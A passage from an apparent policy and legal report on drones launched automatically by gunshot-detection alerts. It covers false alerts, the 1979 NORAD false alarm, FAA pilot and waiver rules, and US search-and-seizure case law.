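The pattern of the delays suggests that the alerts caused them by keeping officers busy. Each alert occupied about three officers for 20 minutes, which added up to roughly 75 officer-hours a day. Dispatching took 27% longer on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 14% longer on better-staffed days. Each additional alert in a day added about six seconds to the district's average dispatch time and eight seconds to its average arrival time. Chicago was also opening police crime centres around the same time, but Topper and Ferrazares found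 similar delays after accounting for the centres' opening dates.

The arrival result is less certain than the dispatch result because about 45% of calls had no recorded arrival time. The study also combines true and false alerts, so it measures the effect of responding to all alerts, not just false ones. Given the precision New York's auditors found, though, much of that effect could come from needless trips.

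Chicago turned the sensors off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that responses to the most urgent calls, excluding those about gunshots, then became 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had lost their sensors. The comparison covers the six months after removal, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). The improvement is about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to installing the sensors, so something else probably contributed. According to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), Robert Vargas, who led the analysis, told a council committee that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation".

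Detroit may be different. A study of the city found that the sensors had no measurable effect on officers' average response time, but that people reported fewer gunshots after they arrived, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*. The drop in reports is a problem for the odds calculated above, because residents who saw something are among the few sources that can show that a microphone was wrong, and a city that relies on its sensors may gradually lose that evidence.

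A department runs out of available drones faster than it runs out of patrol cars. If each launch occupies a drone for 40 minutes, including charging, and the sensors in its area issue an alert every two hours, the drone is busy a third of the time. If alerts tripled, as they do in New York around July 4, it would be busy all evening. A department can watch for this by comparing the number of alerts each hour with its response times to unrelated emergencies. It can also reserve a drone and a pilot for calls from people.

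### Wrong locations and wrong settings

Some errors affect every alert because they are in information the whole system relies on. Roanoke, Virginia, approved 75 gunshot detectors from Flock Safety in April 2026. Tuccille reports in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* that installers had put up 41 of them, 30 in the wrong places, when the city ended the programme. An internal review attributed the misplacements to typing errors, including "Orange Ave." entered more than once as "Grange Ave." The crews had also worked from a list of locations that the council had never approved. The city first counted 16 misplaced sensors and raised the figure to 30 a day later, which suggests that it had no reliable record of where its equipment was.

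No drones were involved in Roanoke. In a drone programme, the harm from a misplaced sensor would depend on whether the software had the sensor's true position. A gunshot system finds the source of a bang by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. If a sensor is on the wrong street but the software has its true position, the calculation still works, and drones will fly accurately over a neighbourhood that nobody agreed to monitor. If the software has the wrong position, the calculation fails. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so recording a microphone's position 100 metres off has the same effect as a timing error of up to 0.3 seconds. The drone may then go to the wrong street and film people who had nothing to do with the sound.

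One sign of a location error is that officers keep finding shell casings some distance from the reported spot, usually in the same direction. A better check is to visit every sensor before the first launch and compare its measured position with the software's records and the approved list. The city can then make a test sound at a known point and see where the system would send the drone. It needs to repeat this after any repair or software update, and it should check settings such as the alert threshold and the list of drones an alert can launch at the same time.

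### How a false missile attack launched real aircraft

The most serious setting error is letting test data into a live system. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the warning displays of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a memorandum to President Carter (forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, 1979). The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one.

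According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brzezinski's assistant woke him with a report of about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In an account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

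Two features of the system stopped the alarm. First, the sensors sent their data directly to other command posts as well as through NORAD's computer. Within about a minute, officers could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Second, the satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor while the radars track a solid object, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Something that causes a false detection in one is therefore unlikely to cause one in the other. Officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

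The command posts also had to hold a series of conferences, each with more senior people, before they could respond to an attack. From January 1979 to June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine conferences on harmless detections and changes to the sensors, and 147 on possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four that reached the next level, a threat assessment. None reached the last level, which would have included the president. The system could therefore tolerate thousands of doubtful detections, because the first level required little more than a conversation.

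Brown took the incident as reassurance that people could override a computer's mistakes. The officers did judge well, but they could do so because they had data to compare with NORAD's faulty display that hadn't passed through it. The safeguards worked too late to stop the fighters from taking off. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that the same alarm could have escalated much further during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

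The cause remained unknown, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after four months of tests, and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it. NORAD built a separate site for testing software. GAO, Congress's auditor, expected this to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). A city can do the same cheaply by making sure that vendors run tests and demonstrations on an account with no drones attached.

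### Measures that break a cascade

It isn't practical to remove every false detection, so a city also needs ways to stop one from spreading. It can begin by requiring independent evidence before each more serious step. A single alert may be enough to launch a drone, but a decision to follow or stop someone should depend on evidence that doesn't come from the alert. In the firework case, the analyst would report an unconfirmed alert, no 911 calls, and two people running with no weapon visible, instead of "two people fleeing a shooting". Officers would then have better reason to ask a question before stopping anyone.

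Alerts should also expire. Somebody running away from a shooting at three metres a second could be anywhere within 360 metres of it after two minutes, and within 1,800 metres after ten. The area to search is then 25 times as large, and nearly everyone in it has no connection with the event. A department could set a limit of, say, five minutes, after which the alert can't start a launch or justify following anyone unless new evidence has arrived. A copy of the original alert in another system doesn't count as new evidence.

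A limit on launches per hour would contain both the loop at Gatwick and the drain on officers in Chicago. New York's alerts in June 2023 averaged 1.3 an hour. If they had arrived independently and at a steady rate, six or more would have come in the same hour once or twice that month. In practice, alerts cluster at night, so a city should calculate its limit from its own records for each time of day. Reaching the limit suggests that something unusual is happening, which on New Year's Eve may include real gunfire, so the system should pass further alerts to a person instead of discarding them.

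Finally, a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. NORAD learned this in June 1980, when a faulty chip began replacing zeros with 2s in its messages to other command posts. The routine test message had the same format as an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, so the stray digits appeared as missiles. NORAD's own screens were clear, and it had no display of the messages it was sending. Its commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway because launch preparations were already under way. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message.

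In the firework case, a resident might call 911 two minutes after the launch to say the neighbours are letting off rockets. The dispatcher can close the alert on one screen while the drone keeps filming and the patrol car, which got the message by radio, keeps driving. To prevent this, the system needs a list of everyone who received each alert, including those told by voice, and should repeat the cancellation until each of them acknowledges it. The drone should stop following the runners at once. The department must also correct its written records, or the runners may remain in a police database as people who fled a shooting.

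## Meeting aviation and vehicle law when nobody presses launch

A city that has estimated its false alerts and limited their spread still needs permission to fly drones. Under the rules American police use today, an alert may start a flight, but every flight must have a qualified pilot who is in charge of it from take-off and responsible for it.

### The pilot who didn't choose the flight

The FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013), a notice on evaluating drone applications, treats an unmanned aircraft as one flown by a pilot, wherever the pilot is. The FAA took this position long before police kept drones in rooftop docks.

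Most civil drones under 55 pounds fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the operation and has final authority over it. The FAA also requires anyone who handles the flight controls to hold a certificate or be supervised by a certified pilot. That rule alone would not cover an automatic launch, because nobody handles the controls, but the requirement for a pilot in command does. This pilot must assess the risks to people and property nearby before take-off and be able to direct the drone during the flight.

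An automatic launch can probably meet these requirements if a certified pilot is on duty, has agreed to take charge of any drone the system launches, and can redirect it as soon as it leaves the dock. The launch is much harder to defend if the pilot first learns of the flight from the drone's video. Final authority over a flight should include the authority to refuse it, so the safest design gives the pilot a few seconds to cancel the launch.

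Police departments can also fly drones as public aircraft under Part 91, the general flight rules. Those rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft from inside their own, which a drone pilot can't do, so the department needs a waiver. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a list of answers for public-safety agencies, explains the fast-track version of this waiver. About 87% of applicants choose the simpler of two options, which generally keeps the drone within 200 feet of the ground and relies on buildings and trees to keep other aircraft away. The rest have equipment that detects other aircraft, so they can fly up to 400 feet.

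For the waiver, the FAA wants to know how the pilot will avoid other aircraft and keep the drone from endangering anyone. The waiver doesn't cover drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes as such, because the FAA considers DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". The waiver's wording also doesn't depend on who started the flight.

The launch software would have to check several conditions. Visibility must be at least three miles, and the drone must stay at least 500 feet below any cloud and 2,000 feet to the side of it. Its anti-collision light must be on, even in daylight. Without separate authorisation, it may not enter an area under a temporary flight restriction, which the FAA might impose over a wildfire, for example. With no dispatcher to remember that a restriction is in force, the system needs a live feed of restrictions and a rule that keeps the drone in its dock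 when the feed fails.

### One pilot and several alerts

The fast-track waiver assumes one pilot for each drone, so a department that wants one pilot to fly several must apply separately, and the FAA decides case by case. Part 107 also forbids one person to fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that FAA officials told a public-safety drone conference these waivers typically limit a pilot to about four drones, depending on the automation, the controls and the mission. John Meehan of the FAA said an applicant must show that going from one drone to three doesn't raise the chance of a collision or an injury on the ground.

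An automatic system can exceed its ratio without anyone noticing, because alerts arrive whether or not a pilot is free. Suppose they come independently at New York's June 2023 average of 1.3 an hour, and each flight occupies its pilot for 20 minutes. The average demand, *a*, is then 1.3 × 20/60, or 0.43 flights at a time. If the city has one pilot, who may fly *m* drones, a standard formula from telephone engineering gives the share of alerts that arrive when the pilot is already at the limit:

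share = (aᵐ ÷ m!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ/m!)

The last column shows what happens if alerts triple, as around July 4.

| Drones allowed per pilot | Alerts that find no pilot free | When alerts triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 57% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

A department with a one-to-one waiver and software that checks only for a charged drone would break the waiver's terms on almost a third of its alerts, by this estimate. The true share would be higher because real alerts cluster at night. The software should check for a free pilot as well as a free drone, and pass the alert to a dispatcher when no pilot is free. Whether one person can watch four drones well is a separate question.

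### When the drone may fly over people

False alerts matter most under the rules on flying over people. The Part 91 waiver allows some drones to fly over people only in a "life-safety emergency". For any other flight over people, the drone must meet one of the safety categories in Part 107. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* explains that these categories are based on the drone's weight and construction and on how badly it would be likely to injure someone. A drone outside those categories needs propeller guards if it weighs 0.88 pounds or less and a parachute if it weighs more. If it lacks the required equipment, the department can ask for a special authorisation.

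The FAA warns departments that "every call out is not a life-safety emergency" and suggests that those planning to send a drone to every call buy a compliant model or a parachute.

In the firework case, a real shooting in the alley would be about as clear a life-safety emergency as police ever meet, while fireworks normally wouldn't be an emergency. The department learns which it was only after the drone has flown over the two runners. The FAA's published answers don't settle whether a reasonable mistake counts as an emergency. If it does, the department would have to defend its belief that there was one, and the rough estimate from Fayetteville is that only about 35% of alerts without a 911 call are real gunfire.

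That might still be enough, because the FAA tells operators to weigh the risk of injuring someone on the ground against the risk of loss of life. A one-in-three chance of a shooting could easily outweigh the small chance that a light drone falls on somebody. The argument is much weaker if the sensors detect a single bang on July 4 and the drone would fly over a street party, since the FAA says flights over open-air assemblies are typically not life-safety emergencies. Once the video shows people lighting rockets, the emergency is over, and a drone flown on that basis should move away from them.

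Meehan told the conference that the FAA is reluctant to let agencies "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders, which his team regularly sees them do when they argue that sending a drone is safer because it keeps officers out of danger. A city can avoid most of this argument by requiring a compliant drone or a parachute when it buys. Officials at the conference advised agencies to check that a model is on the FAA's list for flight over people before spending six figures on it.

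### Part 108 and the organisation that answers for the flight

In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The rules would replace many individual waivers with permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger ones, and would not require a certified pilot (Perkins Coie, *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). They would shift "certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", according to the preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the organisation's drones, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights.

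Whether a coordinator must watch every flight matters a great deal for automatic launch, and published readings of the proposal differ. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, says a supervisor and a coordinator must oversee each operation. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* also lists both as required positions, with coordinators who oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary, but it does so under a heading about certificate holders. According to DroneXL, an operator needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. Under that reading, a drone that the FAA had accepted without that instruction could fly with nobody monitoring it.

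DroneXL's reading is more convincing because it identifies the condition, while the other two are short summaries that may describe only the usual arrangement. It also fits with another part of the proposal: Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* notes that the manufacturer's instructions would set how many drones each coordinator may handle. So the proposal would probably allow an alert to start a flight that nobody watches, and the supervisor and the organisation would be responsible for it. A city attorney would have to read the drone's manual because its instructions would have legal force.

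Coordinators would also have less control than today's pilots. They could use buttons or a touchscreen to change speed, altitude or heading, but the proposal would rule out flying by joystick. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected to losing manual control, and that DroneUp, a drone company, opposed removing the remote pilot. A coordinator who recognised the fireworks could still turn the drone around, but would find it much harder to follow a car through side streets, as a police pilot can now do by hand.

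Police may be able to stay outside Part 108. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary, Nilsson (2025) explains that Part 108 would not apply to operators flying under Part 107 or Part 91. However, the FAA would stop granting new Part 107 waivers for BVLOS flight, so a volunteer rescue group that doesn't qualify for public-aircraft status would probably have to move to Part 108. Nilsson also expects operators with Part 91 waivers to switch as those expire, although hisrestricted examples are mostly commercial, such as farming and package delivery. A police waiver lasts 48 months, so a department that received one in early 2026 may not have to switch until 2030, if at all.

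A contractor flying for the city could apply for a "civic interest" permit, which covers up to 25 drones. According to Pilot Institute, this permit normally doesn't allow flights within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, except in emergencies. On a summer evening, most city neighbourhoods with gunshot microphones would have a group that size within half a mile. The contractor would therefore depend on the emergency exception for nearly every launch, and each false alert would raise the same doubt as it does under today's waiver.

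Two smaller requirements would also affect automatic launch. An operator would have to tell the FAA roughly how many flights a day it expects in each area, so it would need to estimate false alerts before applying. Staff could work no more than 50 hours a week, so keeping one coordinator on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least four people.

The FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule by 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had a statutory deadline of 7 December. In January the FAA had reopened comments on right of way and on the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position, so those provisions may well change.

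Right of way matters at a shooting because a helicopter may also be responding. Under Part 91, the drone's pilot must normally give way to all crewed aircraft, as the FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* confirms. The proposal would in some places give the drone right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which DroneXL says is true of most law-enforcement aircraft. Whatever the final rule provides, a drone that relies on those broadcasts won't detect a helicopter that isn't sending them, so dispatchers need a way to block automatic launches when a helicopter is in the area.

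### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, puts most flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in its "specific" category. The operator must usually assess the risks and obtain an authorisation from the national aviation authority, but for some standard kinds of flight it can submit a declaration instead. Under the regulation as adopted, an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone that takes off automatically on an alert is not autonomous if a pilot can take over. If nobody can, the operator's procedures must assign the pilot's duties for every phase of the flight. The regulation therefore addresses responsibility for flights without a pilot more directly than current American rules do.

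EU aviation law does not cover police, firefighting or border-control flights unless a member state chooses to include them, so a French or German police force has to start with national law. The EU's "specific" category applies more directly to a private firm whose fence sensors launch a security drone.

The United Kingdom kept the 2019 regulation when it left the EU and has since amended it separately. Its Civil Aviation Authority also authorises BVLOS flights based on a risk assessment, and in April 2025 introduced its own version of the European assessment method. An operator approved in one jurisdiction will probably have to justify its flights again in the other.

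### Ground robots and uncrewed boats

A driverless vehicle needs no airspace permission, but it is subject to more local law than a drone. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states decide who may operate vehicles on roads, and cities often control the pavements. Many state traffic codes let the driver of an emergency vehicle pass a red light on an emergency call. A driverless patrol car sent by a gunshot alert has no driver to claim that privilege, and the alert may not qualify as an emergency call, so the car should obey the signals unless state law clearly allows otherwise. Unlike a drone over a crowd, the car can safely stop and wait when something goes wrong.

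The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times, with no exception for an uncrewed boat sent out by a coastal radar. Cameras, microphones and a person ashore may satisfy the rule, but the operator should check this with the maritime authority before connecting the radar to the boat.

### What permission to fly leaves undecided

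Aviation regulators decide whether a flight is safe, not whether it serves a good purpose. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA the power to waive any regulation for a drone operation that is consistent with aviation safety. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) explains that neither the applicant nor the agency has to show that the operation would benefit the public. The FAA lists infrequent first-responder missions among the uses it may favour, but a system that launched on each of New York's 31 alerts a day would fly too often to fit that description.

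A department could therefore follow every aviation rule in the firework case, leaving the FAA no reason to object, and still film two people because of a firework. A certified pilot is on duty with no other drone in the air, the drone carries a parachute and a flashing light, and it stays below 200 feet on a clear night.

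## Checking that surveillance and data law permit the flight and what follows

A flight that the aviation regulator allows can still break surveillance law. A city attorney should check separately whether the law allows the sensor to pick up sound or images, the drone to use its camera, and police to act on the result.

In the firework case, using the microphones to pick up the bangs is almost certainly legal under American law. Filming the alley with the drone is probably legal too, unless the state requires a warrant or an emergency. Stopping the two people is probably unlawful if officers know only that there was one alert and that two people were running. In Europe, police would need legislation covering both the microphones and the drone before switching either on.

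### Whether the sensor may listen or watch

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and they usually need a warrant for it. Nobody can reasonably expect a gunshot or a firework to stay private, so a microphone that keeps only recordings of such sounds raises little difficulty under the amendment.

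Federal and state wiretap laws protect many conversations, even outdoors. In *Commonwealth v. Denison* (2015), a Massachusetts trial judge excluded a recording of a street argument that gunshot-detection microphones had captured. A city's contract should therefore bar the microphone vendor from storing speech or handing it over.

A single plate reader records what any passer-by could see, but a large network of them can reconstruct a driver's movements over weeks, which makes it more like the phone tracking in the cases discussed below.

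### Whether police may stop the runners

Police may briefly stop someone without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. A hunch isn't enough, but the standard is well below "more likely than not". Most American court rulings on gunshot alerts come from cases about stops, but they also help to show whether an alert can justify a flight.

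The Seventh Circuit decided an important federal appeal, *United States v. Rickmon*, in 2020. At 4:40 one morning in Peoria, Illinois, ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on a short dead-end street, then three more. The dispatcher added that callers had seen cars leaving and a man running. An officer arrived about five minutes later, saw one car coming towards him, and stopped it. The passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had been shot in the leg and had a handgun under his seat. His criminal record barred him from having a gun, and he received 75 months in prison.

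Two of the three judges upheld the stop because the officer had information beyond a single ShotSpotter alert. They compared such an alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that it would amount to reasonable suspicion by itself. The judges considered five factors, which the table applies to the firework case.

| Factor | Rickmon | Firework case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the reports | Two alerts, supported by 911 calls | One alert and no call |
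| Danger of the crime | A shooting | A suspected shooting |
| Closeness in time and place | Five and a half minutes, same block | A few minutes, near the same alley |
| Description and traffic | No description, but the only car on the street before dawn | Video of two people running |
| Officer's experience of the area | Frequent calls about gunfire | Perhaps a history of alerts, some of them false |

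The drone gives the police a much better description than the Peoria officer had. It helps them stop the same two people they saw on video, but it doesn't show that those people did anything wrong. Anyone might run from a loud bang, and doing so is less suspicious than running from the police.

Chief Judge Wood dissented in Rickmon because nothing connected the car with the shots except that it was there. The officer had admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. Wood also pointed out that Rickmon's wound suggested he was a victim. Her objection would be stronger in the firework case, where there may have been no shooting.

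The analyst's message doesn't justify the stop. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers can rely on a colleague's bulletin only if the colleague had reasonable suspicion when issuing it. The analyst reported "two people fleeing a shooting" but knew only that there had been an alert and that two people were running. Officers could still walk up to them and ask what happened, provided the two were free to leave. A visible gun, or a caller who described the runners as the shooters, would make a stop much easier to defend.

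Courts sometimes accept weaker evidence when the suspected crime is serious. The Seventh Circuit did so in Rickmon, and three justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar view two years later, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). This makes sense because waiting for proof could let a gunman shoot again. But a gunshot sensor only reports serious crimes, so every false alert would lower the standard for the stop that follows it. *Bang!*, a law-review article critical of Rickmon, argues that police increasingly use ShotSpotter to create reasonable suspicion where there is none.

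The judges in *Rickmon* didn't decide how reliable the alerts were, because the defendant had not pressed the point. In *Commonwealth v. Foster*, a Pennsylvania case, the Innocence Project (2025) argued that only proper empirical testing could show that ShotSpotter is reliable enough to support a stop, and that the system had not been tested this way. Police can reasonably reply by citing *Florida v. Harris* (2013), where the Supreme Court refused to make a drug-sniffing dog's field record decisive. But the Court gave weight to the dog's performance in controlled tests, so a department that relies on *Harris* should have comparable tests of its microphones.

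The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) cites a report that police responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at a child who was lighting fireworks. The legal test for a stop limits how often armed officers confront people because of a loud noise.

### How alerts changed police stops in Chicago

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, provides the best evidence on stops. It examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the roughly one-sixth of alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. As in New York, these figures don't measure the share of alerts that were true.

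The inspectors matched only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a documented stop. Police stopped 1,740 people after those alerts. They patted someone down in 78% of the 1,056 cases, made an arrest in 23%, and recovered a gun in 14%. In one case, officers responding to an alert for a single shot stopped a man walking out from the side of a building. They saw bulges in his pockets, patted him down and found a can of beer, then arrested him for a small amount of crack cocaine.

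The true number of stops was probably higher. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't include the number of a matching alert. The inspectors read 72 of these and found ten in which officers weren't responding to a particular alert but gave the area's history of alerts as a reason for the stop, or for what they did during it. In one, a man had insulted passing officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it was a gun, but it wasn't. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

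Ten reports are too few to show how common this was across Chicago, but they show how false alerts can affect people who were nowhere near the original sound. The Supreme Court lets officers consider whether a stop takes place in a high-crime area, though that isn't enough by itself to justify the stop. If officers count unconfirmed alerts as crime, they may need less evidence to stop someone at a corner where people often let off fireworks. A department should forbid officers to cite unconfirmed alerts, or the flights that followed them, as evidence that an area is dangerous.

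### Whether the drone may look

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s still favour the police. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew over a house at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana in the yard with the naked eye. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The Court held that neither flight was a search, although both yards were part of the curtilage, the area around a home that normally shares its legal protection.

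Riley had no majority opinion. Four justices reasoned that any member of the public could legally have flown where the helicopter did. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, asked instead whether the public flies at that height often enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. Many police drones fly at 200 feet. Helicopters seldom hover over homes at that height, but hobby drones do. Under her test, residents could lose protection as drones become more common.

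The Alaska Supreme Court's *State of Alaska v. Mckelvey* (2024) rejected that approach. After a tip that a man near Fairbanks was growing marijuana, troopers flew past his wooded property at about 600 feet and photographed his greenhouse through a lens that magnified the view roughly nine times. The state argued that anyone in a small plane could have done the same. The court held that the troopers needed a warrant under Alaska's constitution, which explicitly protects privacy.

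The judges' most persuasive reason was that a family can build a fence to block the view from the street but can't block every view from above without giving up its yard. They also noted that drones could make such flights cheap enough to become common. The decision binds only Alaska, but it mentions rulings from Vermont, California and Hawaii that limited aerial observation of homes under their own constitutions. EFF notes that governments elsewhere have used some of the state's arguments, such as that anyone can easily buy the camera, to justify watching people without a warrant.

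In the firework case, the runners are in an alley, where their expectation of privacy is weak. But people also set off fireworks in private backyards, so an alert may send the drone to one. A department can reduce the risk by keeping the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone arrives and by limiting how far it can zoom in on homes. It should be especially careful with heat-sensing cameras, which are useful at night. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from inside was a search.

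### Whether many brief flights could add up to a search

Ciraolo and Riley each concerned one flight over one home. An automatic system could make dozens of flights a day, and more recent cases suggest that surveillance can become a search because of how much it records in total.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records. The Court reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, even though many of those movements happen in public. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning to planes that photographed most of Baltimore. The vote was eight to seven, and people appeared in the images only as "pixelated dots", according to *En Banc Court Shoots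 Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021). The majority still found a search, because police could use the stored images to work out who the dots were and where they had been.

Alert-driven flights record far less. Suppose each of New York's 31 daily alerts launched a drone that filmed an area of 0.02 square miles, or about 230 metres on a side, for 20 minutes. Across the 90 square miles the sensors cover, the average time on camera would be:

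31 × 20 minutes × 0.02 ÷ 90 = 0.14 minutes, or about 8 seconds a day

Baltimore planned to take about 12 hours of images a day, covering 90% of the city, according to Quimbee's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, so the average spot would have been filmed for almost 11 hours a day. In New York, some blocks would be filmed far more than the city's average. A block where fireworks brought a drone every night would be on camera for about ten hours a month.

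Even that might not be enough, because courts disagree about cameras fixed in one place. In *US v. Moore-Bush, US v. Moore* (2022), the First Circuit's judges split evenly on whether it was a search to record the front of a home day and night for eight months with a camera on a utility pole. In *United States v. Gregory* (2025), the Western District of Virginia found no search in a case about pole cameras, although it must follow the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes.

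In June 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene, and received about two hours of Okello Chatrie's location history. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the Court ruled six to three that this was a search, rejecting the government's argument that the period was too short, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

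Part of the majority's reasoning would help someone challenging a drone programme. If only long surveillance were a search, police could stay under any limit by dividing it into shorter pieces. The majority asked whether an officer limited to six hours could request the morning's data and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's. The same objection could be raised against a city that defends 31 flights a day on the ground that each one is short.

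Other parts of the opinion would help the city. The majority said an earlier case about following a car was different because the car stayed on public roads, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. It also held that whether something is a search doesn't depend on how much information police obtain. The government therefore can't excuse a search because it was brief, but a resident might also be unable to argue that many lawful glances add up to an unlawful search. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) criticises the opinion on this point because photographing a house once from the pavement is very different from recording it for months.

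Commentators disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental". In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) leave open whether the decision covers drones, especially those that follow people automatically. They doubt that the limit to public roads will last, because it would let police track everyone up to the door of a church but not inside.

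A city's legal risk probably depends more on what it stores than on how often it flies drones. A drone that films an alley and leaves resembles the plane in Ciraolo. If the police department keeps every video and lets officers search the collection for a person or a car, the collection begins to resemble Baltimore's archive, and searching it may require a warrant even if the flights did not.

Lawsuits over drones haven't yet settled the matter. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), Michigan's Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs in a zoning dispute without deciding whether taking them was a search. In June 2025, the ACLU of Northern California sued Sonoma County over code inspectors' flights above homes. A suit against Chula Vista, home of the first drone-as-first-responder programme, concerned public access to drone videos. None of the three cases involved a drone launched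 by a sensor.

### Whether an alert can be the emergency a state requires

Several states restrict police drones more than the Fourth Amendment does. Alaska requires a warrant or a recognised exception to the warrant rule. Florida and Illinois also generally require a warrant, but their exceptions include cases where the agency has reasonable suspicion that it must act swiftly to prevent imminent danger to life. Illinois police who use this exception must report the flight to the local prosecutor within 24 hours. Legislatures amend these statutes often, so an attorney should check the current text.

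A department could argue that any gunshot alert meets this test. Gunfire is dangerous, late help may be useless, and reasonable suspicion doesn't require the danger to be more likely than not. A chance of about one in three, the rough estimate from Fayetteville for alerts without a 911 call, seems enough reason to look.

But that estimate is for alerts that the vendor's staff had already reviewed, and software alone would probably do worse. Real gunfire also doesn't always put someone in imminent danger, and Fayetteville police very rarely identified a victim after an alert when nobody had called. If courts treat an alert as an anonymous tip, they may want other evidence to support it before they accept that there was an emergency.

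The agency must also have the suspicion before the drone takes off. In Rickmon, the judges refused to let the government rely on a 911 call that the dispatcher had never passed on to the officer, because information he didn't have could not justify what he did. A court might similarly refuse to count an alert that no employee had seen. The agency could reply that it made the judgement in advance, when it decided which alerts should launch a drone. That reply is much stronger if the rule covers only a narrow set of alerts, such as multiple gunshots confirmed by a trained reviewer, than if it covers every sound the software classifies as gunfire.

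On balance, an unreviewed alert is a weak basis for claiming an emergency, so a department in one of these states should have a person check it before launch. Virginia's statute makes this clearer than most, because it allows a flight without a warrant when drone use "is determined to be necessary" to relieve an immediate danger to a person. That wording is hard to reconcile with a launch that nobody considered.

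The reason for the flight can also limit what the drone does next. Illinois lets police send drones to dispatched calls for service, but only to find or help victims or to coordinate the emergency response. In the firework case, a dispatcher could send a drone under that rule to look for someone who had been shot, but the rule wouldn't cover following two people down the alley as suspects.

### What necessity and proportionality require in Europe

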